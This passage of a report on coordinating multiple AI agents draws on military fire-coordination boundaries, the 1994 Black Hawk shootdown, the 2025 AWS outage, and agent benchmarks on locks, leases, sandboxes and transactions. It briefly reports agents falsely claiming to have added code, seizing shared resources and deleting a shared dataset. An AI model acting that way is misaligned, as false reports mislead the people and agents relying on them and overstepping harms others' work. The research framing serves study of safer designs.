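People can dispute who owns an area even when they agree on its boundaries. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint Fire Drill* describes a dispute in which the Army, supported by the Navy and Marine Corps, wanted the land or naval commander to have primacy over all fires in the area of operations. Only the Air Force objected, because this would have put nearly all its combat aircraft under a ground commander.

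Boundaries also need a procedure for crossing them. A commander whose mission covers the whole theatre may operate in another commander's area but must coordinate with its owner. If the mission would do harm there, the visiting commander changes the plan, settles the matter with the owner, or takes it to the joint force commander above them both. When a boundary moves, the staff announces its new position and when the change takes effect, then confirms with liaison officers that every affected unit has the information.

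Dividing a battlefield into areas assumes that commanders can locate the forces involved, that an attack mainly affects the place it hits, and that everyone has the same current map. Artillery fits these assumptions well because a shell has a known range and blast radius. A staff officer can measure on a map whether it is safe to fire.

### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

A system of zones can fail even in the air, where most of these conditions should hold. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed the Air Force's investigation.

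Both pairs of aircraft belonged to the same operation, which protected Kurds in northern Iraq and kept Iraqi aircraft out of the airspace north of the 36th parallel. Friendly aircraft were not to enter this no-fly zone until fighters had searched it. An AWACS, a large radar plane, tracked all the aircraft. One of its controllers handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. Pilots entering the zone had to change their radio frequency and one of their electronic identification codes.

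Nearly every part of this system treated helicopters differently from other aircraft. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, explain that the Black Hawks had an official exemption from waiting for the fighters because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town inside the zone. Nobody had told the fighter pilots about this exemption. The daily flight order listed times for other aircraft but only "as required" for the helicopters, because their schedule was uncertain.

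The handover between controllers didn't happen either. Helicopters usually stayed close to the edge of the zone, so the AWACS crews routinely left them with the controller for traffic outside it. That day the Black Hawks flew on from Zakhu toward Irbil, deep in the zone. The outside controller thought they were still near the boundary, and the inside controller didn't know about them.

The helicopters also stayed on the outside radio frequency. The operation's commander had heard this described as a safety measure, because the Black Hawks lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. But it could have made them safer only if the fighters had switched to a mode the helicopters could receive. The fighters' procedures required this for several types of aircraft, but not for the Black Hawk.

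The F-15s entered about an hour after the helicopters and soon found two slow aircraft on their radar. The pilots reported the contacts to the AWACS twice. The first time, the crew answered that it had no contact there. The second time, the outside controller confirmed a contact but did not say it might be friendly. The fighters' electronic queries brought no lasting friendly response, so each pilot flew past once to look. The lead pilot had three or four seconds to look and mistook the Black Hawks, which carried extra fuel tanks, for Iraqi Hind helicopters. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters.

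As another safeguard, the rules required pilots who met an unidentified aircraft to report it to an officer on the AWACS who had the authority to stop them. These pilots didn't report it. The officer knew about the encounter anyway, but testified that he had no idea they would act so quickly. GAO also corrected the Air Force's explanation of the electronic failure. The head of the investigation had blamed the helicopters' outdated code, which was meant for flying outside the zone. With the settings the pilots described, the fighters should have received a response regardless of the code, and nobody has established why they didn't.

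One official who took part in the later inquiries counted more than 130 mistakes. Yet the operation had run for over 1,000 days and 50,000 flight hours without a major accident. In *Friendly Fire*, a book about the shootdown, Snook explains this as "practical drift", the gradual separation of what people do from what written procedures require. Leveson and colleagues point out that the drift was probably efficient at first. Handing a helicopter from one controller to another and back for a short flight near the boundary must have seemed a waste of time, and skipping the handoff caused no trouble until the helicopters did something unusual.

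The people in charge had little chance of noticing. The task force commander sometimes flew with the F-16 squadron, where he saw the helicopters' schedules in the daily orders and assumed that every squadron received them. That squadron's leader had made a special effort to get them, but the F-15 squadron's leader had not. Helicopter pilots had given a warning six months earlier, when they complained that friendly fighters kept locking radar onto them.

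Several of the immediate fixes kept the boundaries and gave the two sides more information about each other. The daily orders now listed the helicopters' flight times, and the Black Hawks got radios that could reach the fighters. Before entering the zone, crews had to confirm by voice that their identification equipment worked. Commanders also tightened the rules for firing on helicopters, and the Army painted white stripes on the rotor blades.

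Some causes of the shootdown have no clear counterpart among AI agents. For example, officials thought that rivalry with the F-16 pilots had made the F-15 pilots eager to shoot. An agent can also reread the full rules before every action, which a pilot can't do in flight. But the unannounced exemption could easily recur. If a deployer lets one agent into another's area without updating the second agent's instructions, that agent will be as badly informed as the F-15 pilots were. Drift could recur too, because the people who maintain the agents' permissions tend to let a temporary exception become permanent if it causes no trouble.

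### Separate areas that share services

Software agents can interfere with each other even when each stays in its own area, unlike the fighters and helicopters, which had to be in the same airspace to meet.

Dividing a domain can fail even though networks have internal borders. Marine Corps Association's *Maneuver Warfare in Cyberspace* argues that the routers and separate networks that make up cyberspace already provide "inherent boundaries", so commanders could be assigned areas of it just as they are assigned areas of land. A company could do the same by giving one agent the sales department's machines and another the warehouse's. But both departments probably use the same login system and may store their records in the same database.

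A small calculation shows how quickly such overlaps build up. Suppose ten agents have entirely separate territories, and each relies on 3 of the company's 100 shared services, chosen at random. For any two agents, the chance that they have no service in common is

(97 × 96 × 95) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.912,

because the second agent's three services must all come from the 97 that the first doesn't use. The chance of an overlap is therefore about 8.8%, which sounds low. But ten agents form 45 pairs, so on average about four pairs overlap. The chance that no two agents share anything is only about 1%.

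| Agents | Pairs | Average number of overlapping pairs | Chance that no services overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 6 | 15 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 10 | 45 | 4.0 | 1% |

The same arithmetic explains why a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. Adding services helps less than one might expect, because ten agents would need about 600 services to choose from for an even chance of no overlap.

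Sharing a service causes harm only when one agent changes it in a way that matters to another, perhaps by restarting it or editing its settings. Thousands of programs can use one login system if none of them alters it. If each agent has a 10% chance of making a harmful change to each service it uses, the chance that at least one agent disturbs another is about 50%. If each agent's chance is 1%, the overall chance falls to about 7%. A deployer can therefore greatly reduce the risk by restricting who may change shared services, even if it can't reduce the overlaps.

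Real agents don't choose their services at random, so conflicts can be more or less likely than random choice would suggest. A few services are far more popular than the rest. If all ten agents need the login system, all 45 pairs overlap there, and one careless restart interrupts nine other tasks. But a deployer that knows its own systems can divide the domain so that agents with many services in common don't work at the same time. An autonomous cyber agent on someone else's network would rarely have that knowledge, and neither would its deployer.

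### Effects that spread and targets that move

The rule that an attack beyond the coordination line must do no harm behind it depends on distance, but on a network, distance does little to limit which machines an action affects. Two machines in the same rack may be independent of each other, while a machine on another continent depends on both. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) quotes a passage of US military doctrine on how acting on one target can affect a related one. The passage concerns intended effects, but unwanted ones can follow the same connections. The mobile network applications described earlier had this problem when one of them cut power in cells that another relied on.

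A deployer could respond by drawing areas around groups of systems that affect one another, wherever they are. This works when the groups are small. In a closely connected network, the groups may keep growing as people discover more dependencies, until one agent owns nearly everything and the others have nothing to do.

Some units don't fit into a single area. Under the same doctrine, according to DefenseScoop, global cyber forces are expected to support several regional commands at once, so that a threat that first appears in one region can be dealt with everywhere. This makes sensible use of scarce specialists, but it means they routinely work in areas that belong to others.

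Separate areas can also fail when targets move between them. A cloud system can restart a program on a different machine, with a different address, in seconds, whereas an army's front line usually moves slowly enough for staff to redraw the map and tell everyone. If one agent's area is "machines 1 to 50", the programs in it may change several times a day without anyone deciding to change them.

Programs that move between machines are probably the easiest of these problems to solve on a deployer's own systems. The deployer can define each area by a label on the program, such as the team that owns it, so that the program stays in the same area wherever it runs. The agent then has to read the label just before it acts, because what it saw while planning may be out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have a similar rule for targets that appear suddenly. A unit may have only minutes to attack,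 but it must still identify the target. Labels don't help much on a network that the deployer doesn't run, because it can't put them there.

### Secret areas and unplanned routes

A boundary works only if those who might cross it know about it, but a complete map of boundaries also shows where everyone is working. An intelligence unit may accept a small risk of interference rather than let dozens of colleagues know its targets. The same trade-off applies to AI agents, and an opponent who captures one instance might also read the map in its memory.

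Armies have a partial solution in the restricted target list, which names targets that planners may attack only under certain conditions. Planners can respect an entry without knowing why it is there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staffs to set protective measures around the entries, and warn that failing to do so may harm civilians or damage nearby "friendly equities", meaning their own side's interests. A deployer could give each agent a similar list without reasons. The list would still reveal what the deployer cares about, and adding decoys to hide this would close off places where the agents could usefully work.

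Secrecy is rarely an obstacle for a company's coding agents, but it may well be decisive in intelligence work. A map of who covers which area, whether secret or public, also doesn't settle a dispute between units that want different things from the same target, as the US military and the CIA did with a website in 2008.

AI agents are also less predictable than the units armies designed carve-outs for. In the talk C4ISRNET reported, Cole described planners who assigned a cyber unit both an area and "the effect that you're going to have". A planner who knows both can judge in advance whether the unit will disturb its neighbours. An AI agent often receives only a goal and works out the steps as it goes. If the direct route is blocked, it looks for another, which may lead through a system in another agent's area.

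Telling an agent to stay inside its area is weak protection. In tests by Xie and colleagues, a general request to avoid affecting other work made little difference, although a precise boundary might work better. Permissions are more dependable because they don't rely on the agent's judgement. An agent without write access to a folder can't change it. Separate working copies and sandboxes, discussed in the next section, apply this idea to a whole workspace.

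Permissions only work on systems where the deployer controls them. When an agent is on another organisation's network, the deployer can have the harness block any proposed action outside the agent's permitted area. But this requires knowing where the action will take effect, which is often unknown on an unfamiliar network. A strict boundary can also leave an agent unable to finish its task. The agent then needs a way to ask to cross the boundary, as a commander would, and somebody with the authority to answer.

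### Separate code that doesn't fit together

The best evidence on how well carve-outs work comes from programming, because researchers can combine the agents' pieces and test the result. The two agents in the online shop example never edited the same lines, yet their combined program charged customers the wrong price. *CooperBench*, in which two agents each add one feature to the same program, tests how well agents do when they have to set the boundary themselves.

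Khatua and colleagues built 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and can take up to 100 actions, including sending messages to its partner. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. Before the tests run, a small language model resolves trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so that these don't count as failures. The agents may divide the work differently, as long as the merged program passes both sets of tests.

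The two features in a task are always compatible, which the researchers confirmed by writing a joint solution that passed all the tests. But the features tend to need changes in the same part of the program. In 77.3% of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions for the two features conflicted when merged, so giving each agent separate files would not have been enough in most cases.

Pairs of agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent doing both jobs. The single agent had to build the same features, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination on easy tasks but not on harder ones. The gap was smaller on the hardest tasks because the single agent mostly failed too.

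The agents were fairly good at drawing boundaries. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs when one of the agents sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% when neither did. Runs without conflicts averaged 32.6 references to exact line numbers, compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. An agreement such as "you take lines 10 to 40 and I'll take the rest" prevents two agents from editing the same line.

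Khatua and colleagues distinguish between spatial coordination, which settles who edits which lines, and semantic coordination, which settles what the code has to do. Dividing the code into separate areas provides only the spatial kind, which didn't make the combined program work significantly more often in their study. In one failed run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it was there. Its partner relied on this, but the merged code didn't contain the check. The agents worked in separate copies, which kept them from damaging each other's work but also kept the partner from verifying the report. The researchers read 50 failed runs closely and attributed 32% of them to broken commitments like this one.

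In the successful runs, agents tended to make specific agreements that both sides explicitly confirmed. Khatua and colleagues propose that agents go further by pasting the exact first line of each function they share, which states the inputs it needs. They also suggest testing the combined code before either agent declares itself finished. These measures cover what passes between the agents' areas, which the agents need to agree on as well as how to divide the domain.

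The researchers chose features that were likely to collide, so the 25% figure is weak evidence about ordinary programming. Xia and colleagues combined real changes to Django and found that they almost never clashed, but people had already reviewed those changes. Together, the two results suggest that separate areas work well for most pairs of changes but badly for the minority that affect the same part of a program. The deployer may not know in advance which pairs those are.

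None of these experiments involved agents on a live network. Agents assigned to separate areas of a network could probably still take incompatible actions, and these conflicts may be harder to manage because a network has no merge step where someone can test the combined result before it takes effect.

### When separate areas are enough

Despite these problems, carve-outs have advantages. They take almost no work to set up, and agents that stay apart don't use tokens updating each other. In *CooperBench*, messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. Boundaries also save time, which is why armies have permissive lines. A unit that knows it is alone beyond such a line can act without asking. When something breaks, it is usually clear whose area it was in.

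For agents in a contested network, the greatest advantage of separate areas may be that they keep working when communications fail. An agent that has lost contact with its controller can't negotiate or ask for permission, but it can still follow the last boundary it received. That boundary may be out of date, so it should have an expiry time, after which the agent stops or does only what is safe everywhere.

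Separate areas are enough when the work is separable, as in translating 500 documents or checking 200 unconnected websites for broken links. The work on Carlini's compiler was also separable until the agents all faced one large problem. A practical test is whether any agent will change something that another agent relies on. If none will, the agents can share any number of services.

If the areas share only a few things, the deployer can keep the division and handle those things separately. Each shared service gets an owner, as the ground between two military areas does, and the other agents may use the service but not change it. The deployer announces any exception to everyone it affects, including agents that seem unlikely to encounter the exempted one. In software, someone also tests the combined result, because areas that work on their own can still fail together.

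In the remaining cases, several agents have to change the same thing. Permanent ownership is too rigid for that because the owner may be idle while the others wait, so it makes more sense for the agents to take turns.

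## Locks, leases and isolation

Before agents can take turns, each needs a way to claim a resource so that the others know to wait. Database designers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and most of their methods also apply to AI agents. The main difference is that a database operation usually takes milliseconds, while an agent may spend minutes reasoning between reading a file and changing it. During that time, another agent may change the same file. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this gap causes many failures that people blame on poor communication between agents.

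### How an agent claims a resource

The simplest claim is a lock. An agent asks a lock service for exclusive use of a file, reads it, saves its change and releases the lock. Any other agent that asks in the meantime has to wait.

To prevent conflicts, an agent has to hold its lock from reading through writing. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested four simulated agents that tried to cancel or modify the same customer orders. When the agents locked an order only during each step and released it while planning, they produced 4.9 conflicting results per run, about as many as with no locks. Holding the lock throughout removed the conflicts but made agents wait in 75% of cases.

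An agent that crashes while holding a lock never releases it, and the others wait forever. A lease avoids this by expiring after a set time, so the service can give the file to another agent without finding out what happened to the first. But the first agent may only have stalled, and when it resumes, it may carry on as if it still held the lease.

In a critique of the Redlock locking algorithm, Kleppmann (2016) explains how a fencing token prevents this. The token is a number that rises with each new lease, and the agent presents it whenever it uses the file. Suppose agent A gets a 60-second lease and then stalls for 90 seconds.

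| Time | Event | Highest token the storage system has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A gets a lease with token 33, reads the file and stalls | 33 |
| 60 s | A's lease expires | 33 |
| 65 s | B gets a lease with token 34 and reads the file | 34 |
| 75 s | B saves its change | 34 |
| 90 s | A resumes and tries to save its change with token 33 | 34 |

The storage system rejects A's write because 33 is lower than 34. A then has to get a new lease, read B's version and work out its change again. Without tokens, the storage system couldn't detect that A's write was late. It would let A overwrite B's change, and both agents would report success.

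B has to present its token when it reads as well as when it writes. Otherwise, if A had resumed after 70 seconds, the storage system would have accepted A's write because it had not yet received a higher token. B would then have overwritten A's change with one based on the older file.

A can still write too late even if it checks the time just before saving. Kleppmann points out that A can stall between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write, as in an incident at GitHub in which data took about 90 seconds to arrive.

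Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect data, and only the second kind needs this much care. If an effort-saving lock occasionally fails, two agents do the same job and the deployer loses a little money. The claim files in Carlini's compiler project were mostly effort-saving locks. A lock that prevents agents from corrupting a customer database has to work every time, so it needs fencing tokens and a storage system that checks them.

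The optimistic method avoids waiting. An agent reads version 7 of a file, works on it, and asks the storage system to save the change only if the file is still at version 7. If another agent has already saved version 8, the storage system rejects the write and the first agent has to start again from the new version. This method uses no locks, so no agent can forget to release one. Some check is still necessary. In an experiment described in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry with no check and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

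Optimistic checks work best when conflicts are rare. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed 5,936 merges of overlapping changes by coding agents and found textual conflicts in 21.1%. The rest merged without one, although some may have contained hidden faults like the one in the online shop's price cache.

Large changes are more likely to fail the check. If each file has a 2% chance of changing while an agent works, a change that depends on one file fails 2% of the time, and one that depends on 40 files fails about 55% of the time (1 − 0.98^40). An agent with a big task may have to restart repeatedly while others finish small ones.

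### The AWS outage of October 2025

An out-of-date check caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the system that managed DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. DNS records translate a service's name into the numerical addresses of the machines that provide it.

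A program called the DNS Planner regularly produced plans listing the machines that should handle requests to DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, ran independently in separate groups of data centres so that the system could survive losing one group. Each Enactor took the latest plan, checked once that it was newer than the last plan applied, and then applied it to DynamoDB's many service names one after another.

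The outage then developed in four steps:

1. One Enactor passed the check but fell far behind, because it had to keep retrying some of its updates.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced the new plan with its own much older one. Its earlier check was no longer valid.
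4. The second Enactor ran a clean-up step that deleted very old plans. One of them was the plan that had just gone live, so all the addresses for that name disappeared.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, customers and other AWS services couldn't make new connections to DynamoDB through that name. Deleting the live plan also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 a.m., but resulting failures lasted until the following afternoon.

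Leases caused some of the delay. AWS uses them to keep track of the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines, and renewing a lease required DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed new leases that attempts timed out, which created more work. The system made no progress until engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some of the machines that managed the leases. A deployer with thousands of agents could have the same problem if all the agents had to renew their leases after an interruption.

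These programs followed fixed rules and did no reasoning, unlike AI agents. The same failure can still happen with AI agents, because it required only several workers changing the same thing and a long delay between a check and an action. AI agents often have longer delays than these programs normally did.

The Enactors used transactions to ensure that each name received a complete and consistent plan, but a complete old plan could still replace a complete new one. If the DNS service had compared the plans' ages at every write, as a storage system compares fencing tokens, it would have refused the old plan. The clean-up step also needed to check whether a plan was in use before deleting it. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

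### Cursor's experiments with locks

AI agents can also misuse locks. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how Cursor first gave its coding agents equal status and a shared coordination file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, using a lock to prevent two agents from claiming the same task.

Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, tried to acquire it again when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin puts their output at that of one to three agents and adds that more prompting didn't help.

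Better design could have prevented some of these problems. With leases, forgotten locks would have expired, and the harness could have acquired and released locks for the agents. Carlini's agents avoided the bottleneck by using a separate claim file for each task.

Cursor then tried optimistic checks. Agents could read the shared state freely, but a write failed if the state had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents became cautious, making small, safe changes and avoiding difficult problems. They made little progress despite a lot of activity. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, and Lin's later account describes the caution as a general problem of agents with equal roles, so the optimistic checks may not have caused it.

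Next, Cursor divided the agents into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task without coordinating with the others. At first, another agent judged after each cycle whether to continue. In one test, the agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Hundreds of workers ran at once and added their changes to the same branch with few conflicts. In another project, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another, with about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The changes still needed careful review.

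In the final design, each worker had its own copy of the code and sent a report to the planner that had requested the task. The system peaked at about 1,000 commits per hour and made 10 million tool calls in a week.

Cursor reached this speed partly by removing checks. An agent that reviewed and merged everyone's work soon became a bottleneck, so Cursor dropped it and let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor also dropped the requirement that every commit be completely correct, because one small mistake could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. It accepted a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin suggests having an agent clean up a separate branch before release.

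This compromise suits software that nobody uses until its release, but not a live network, where changes take effect immediately. Cursor's accounts also don't establish how much each change helped, because they contain no controlled comparison and the models improved during the project.

Each worker had its own copy, but all of them still shared the machine. Hundreds of agents compiling code at once overloaded the disk. Git and Cargo, two common programming tools, also use shared locks, which one programmer would rarely notice but which slowed hundreds of agents.

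### Instructions and enforcement

Prompting failed to make Cursor's agents use locks properly, and it only slightly reduced seizures in *ClashBench*. Xie and colleagues conclude that shared systems need stronger protections, including limits on what agents can do. Yang and colleagues consider prompts a low-effort measure with "limited, brittle guarantees".

A deployer can enforce separation between agents by giving each one only the permissions its task requires (least privilege) and by setting quotas on the disk space, memory or processing time it can use. The deployer can also give each agent a separate working copy of the files, or run it in a sandbox that restricts its access to the rest of the machine.

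*Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that lets an agent see shared files but saves its changes in a private layer. The deployer can later apply the changes, discard them or keep them separate. One version can limit the layer's size, and an agent that reaches the limit gets an ordinary "disk full" error. If the agent that cleared the downloads folder had worked in this sandbox, the dataset would have disappeared only from that agent's view. The other agent would have lost the dataset only if the deployer had applied the deletion, so a person or program still has to review the changes.

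Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared instructions with separate working copies. In both set-ups, a manager agent assigned work to several programming agents. In the first, the programmers shared a workspace, and the manager gave them different files and warned them not to interfere with one another's work. In the second, each programmer had its own copy and merged its changes after testing them. The scores below are percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

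| Benchmark | One agent | Shared workspace with instructions | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench: reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Commit0-Lite: writing software libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

Separate copies did best on both benchmarks. On PaperBench, the team that relied on instructions did worse than a single agent, perhaps because a research paper doesn't come with a file structure that the manager can divide.

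The team with separate copies got better results but cost about twice as much as a single agent on PaperBench and four times as much on Commit0-Lite. It also took longer on both because the manager merged changes one at a time. Increasing the team from four programmers to eight on Commit0-Lite lowered the score.

Giving each agent a separate copy delays conflicts until the merge, when software can check for them. *Aegis OS* (2026) reports tests in which three coding agents changed different functions in one file. When they wrote directly to the shared file, the last agent to write erased the other two agents' work. In ten further trials, two agents edited the same line. Direct writing never gave a warning, whereas the Aegis OS system detected all ten conflicts, refused the second change and identified the line. The system could also compile the combined code before changing the shared file,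 which caught all ten cases where one agent had renamed something another still used. The researchers designed all these conflicts, so the perfect scores don't show how well the system would handle unfamiliar ones.

Enforcement can also prevent useful work. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tests a system in which a planning model declares which parts of the code each agent will change, and an ordinary program then decides whether the agents can work at the same time. Nikolaev ran 30 pairs of tasks from *CooperBench*, half of them likely to conflict, three times under each of four methods.

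Without restrictions, both features worked in 23.3% of runs. A strict version of the system raised this to 50.0%, but it did so by making the agents take turns in 96.7% of runs, including most runs where they could safely have worked together. Always making them take turns had the same success rate and a slightly shorter estimated time.

A more selective version allowed more parallel work but blocked any change outside the declared parts. It stopped 46 of 90 runs, and success fell to 22.2%. In 45 of those 46, the declaration included the right file but not the right part of it. Agents plan as they go, so a system that enforces declarations needs a way to extend them during the task. The sample was small and came from only seven tasks, but an agent exploring an unfamiliar network would probably have the same difficulty.

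### Transactions for agents

An agent can check that a file hasn't changed before saving it and still save work based on something else that has changed. Database designers therefore use a stricter standard called serialisability, which lets tasks run at the same time but requires the result to be the same as if they had run one after another in some order.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a live cluster, a group of machines that run services together. A faulty update had put the wrong software version on three services. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one service, using whatever version that service was running.

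Agent A listed the services to repair before the trial copy existed. Agent B then read the faulty version and made the trial copy from it. Next, A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and would receive real traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the correct version. Giving each agent its own area to write in wouldn't have prevented the error, because the two agents never changed the same object.

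Lyu and colleagues provide the most informative measurements of concurrency control for AI agents because they compared five methods on the same tasks. They built ten pairs of conflicting tasks, based on office work and cloud repairs, and ran each pair ten times with each method. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | Average speed compared with taking turns | Main result |
|---|---|---|
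| Taking turns | 1× | Reference for correctness and cost |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Only 13% of trials had a correct result |
| Locks held until the task ends | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic checks, with a full restart after a conflict | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | Correctness within 5% of taking turns, with 1.15 times the tokens |

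A deadlock happens when each of two agents holds something the other needs. Deadlocks were common because agents read widely at the start and locked everything they read. Under the optimistic method, almost any change by the other agent could force a restart because agents read so widely, and restarting threw away minutes of work.

CoAgent instead relies on the agent's ability to repair its own plan. The system gives the agents a fixed order at the start but lets them work at the same time. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, the system notifies the later agent of the change. That agent decides whether the change matters and, if so, redoes only the affected part. When changes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, the system reverses and reapplies them itself, using an undo action that each tool prepared in advance.

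In the example with the trial copy, B received a notice that the service's version had changed and updated that one setting in its copy. The pair finished correctly in 32.8 seconds. Taking turns took 50.2 seconds, locks took 53.1, and optimistic checks took 63.7.

The fixed order is necessary because notices alone can keep agents working forever. Suppose agents A and B each have a number that starts at 8, and each must set its own number to half of the other's. If both respond to every change, A sets its number to 4, B responds with 2, A responds with 1, and so on. If A comes first in the order, it sets its number to 4 and ignores B's later changes. B then sets its number to 2 and both stop, with the same result as if A had finished before B started.

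In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. That error rate may be acceptable for office work but not where a single mistake is serious. The tests also involved only two agents at a time. Still, the method relies less on an agent's judgement than a general instruction to be careful does, because the agent learns exactly what changed and doesn't have to decide which task comes first.

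To send the right notices, the system needs a record of what every agent has read and changed. Lyu and colleagues report that *S-Bus*, which is designed to reconstruct this record from network traffic, missed 74% of the reads in one of its own tests. CoAgent avoids the problem by requiring agents to use tools that declare what they read and change. Limiting agents to such tools doesn't necessarily make them less capable. In a separate test on 71 cloud tasks, an agent with this limit completed 63, compared with 45 for an agent with unrestricted command-line access. The restricted agent may have done better because it could use the list of tools as a guide to what to check.

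### Actions that can't be undone and systems the deployer doesn't control

Some actions can't be undone. Atomix, which Mohammadi and colleagues built, sorts actions by whether it can reverse them, delay them, or do neither. It can cancel a refundable hotel booking, perhaps for a fee. It can't take back an email after sending it, so it holds the email until the rest of the transaction is certain to succeed.

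The researchers tested Atomix on 500 transactions that failed and should have sent no message. Atomix sent none, as did two other methods that also held messages back, while a system that relied on undoing earlier actions sent 400. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the messages, Atomix sent 300 of them, so the protection depends on someone classifying every action correctly.

Holding an action back also limits what the agent can do next. For example, it can't read the reply to an email that hasn't gone out. If a transaction contains two irreversible actions, such as a payment and an email, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that software on the deployer's side can't prevent this unless the outside services support a joint commitment.

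Even a reversible action may have lasting effects. If an agent closes a network connection and reopens it ten seconds later, a payment that was using it may have failed. Other people and programs can also see the temporary change and act on it before the system undoes it.

Most of these protections also require control over the resource. A storage system has to check fencing tokens and version numbers, and a service on someone else's network won't do this for outside agents. The deployer usually can't copy such a network or restore it from a snapshot. Lyu and colleagues note that many live databases and clusters can't be copied and merged in this way. The network's administrators will also make changes outside the deployer's tools, so the record behind any transaction will be incomplete.

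A deployer can still run a lock service for its own instances. The harness could require a valid lease before every action on a machine, which would usually keep two instances from acting there at once. Since the machine can't reject a late action, preventing overlap depends on timing. With a 60-second lease, for example, the harness could stop starting actions 50 seconds after the lease is granted, and the service could wait until 70 seconds have passed before giving the machine to another instance. The 20-second gap allows for small clock errors and short delays, but it wouldn't cover an action that stalled for 90 seconds after the harness approved it.

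An instance that loses contact with the lock service can't renew its lease, so it has to stop when the lease expires, even if its work is half finished. None of the experiments on AI agents tested this situation, because they all ran on systems that the researchers or deployers controlled. Autonomous cyber agents on someone else's network would have to rely more on their deployer dividing the work between instances beforehand.

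## Central assignment and negotiation between agents

A deployer can divide work beforehand only if it knows what the work will be. When agents discover work as they go, a central orchestrator can keep dividing it while they run. Without an orchestrator, the agents have to settle conflicts among themselves by bargaining, following a common rule or voting.

### How an orchestrator prevents collisions

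Suppose a company wants its agents to update 40 servers overnight. The orchestrator splits the work into tasks, works out what each task will affect, and records which agent is doing what. If two tasks involve restarting the same database, it holds back the second until the agent doing the first reports that it has finished. At the end it collects the results and checks that they fit together. The agents never have to decide which of them should give way, a decision that agents in *ClashBench* often got wrong.

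Central assignment works only while the orchestrator's information is current and its messages get through. If an agent stops reporting, the orchestrator can't easily tell whether the agent has crashed or is still working. Reassigning the task too early puts two agents on it, and waiting too long leaves it undone.

A mistake by a central planner can also affect the whole team. *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, describes one that misjudged the team's progress. Every robot stood idle, and the team was slow to deal with a missing object.

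*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of teams of language-model agents, warns that a controller may not keep up as the team grows. If the controller needs 30 seconds to read a report and assign the next task, and each task takes ten minutes, the controller can keep about 20 agents busy. With 40, each agent spends about half its time waiting. Cursor spread this load when it moved to several planners, each with its own workers.

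Language models also have trouble directing large teams. In *Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers* (2026), a central model had to give every member of a simulated flock its own acceleration. As the flock grew, the model more often produced the wrong number of commands and had to try again. A deployer can avoid some of these mistakes by having the model split up the goal while an ordinary program tracks the agents and what each one holds.

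In the software projects tested in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight agents. In larger teams, both total token use and token use per agent rose.

### How errors spread with and without a centre

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They used nine models and six sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

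| Organisation | How the agents work | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification |
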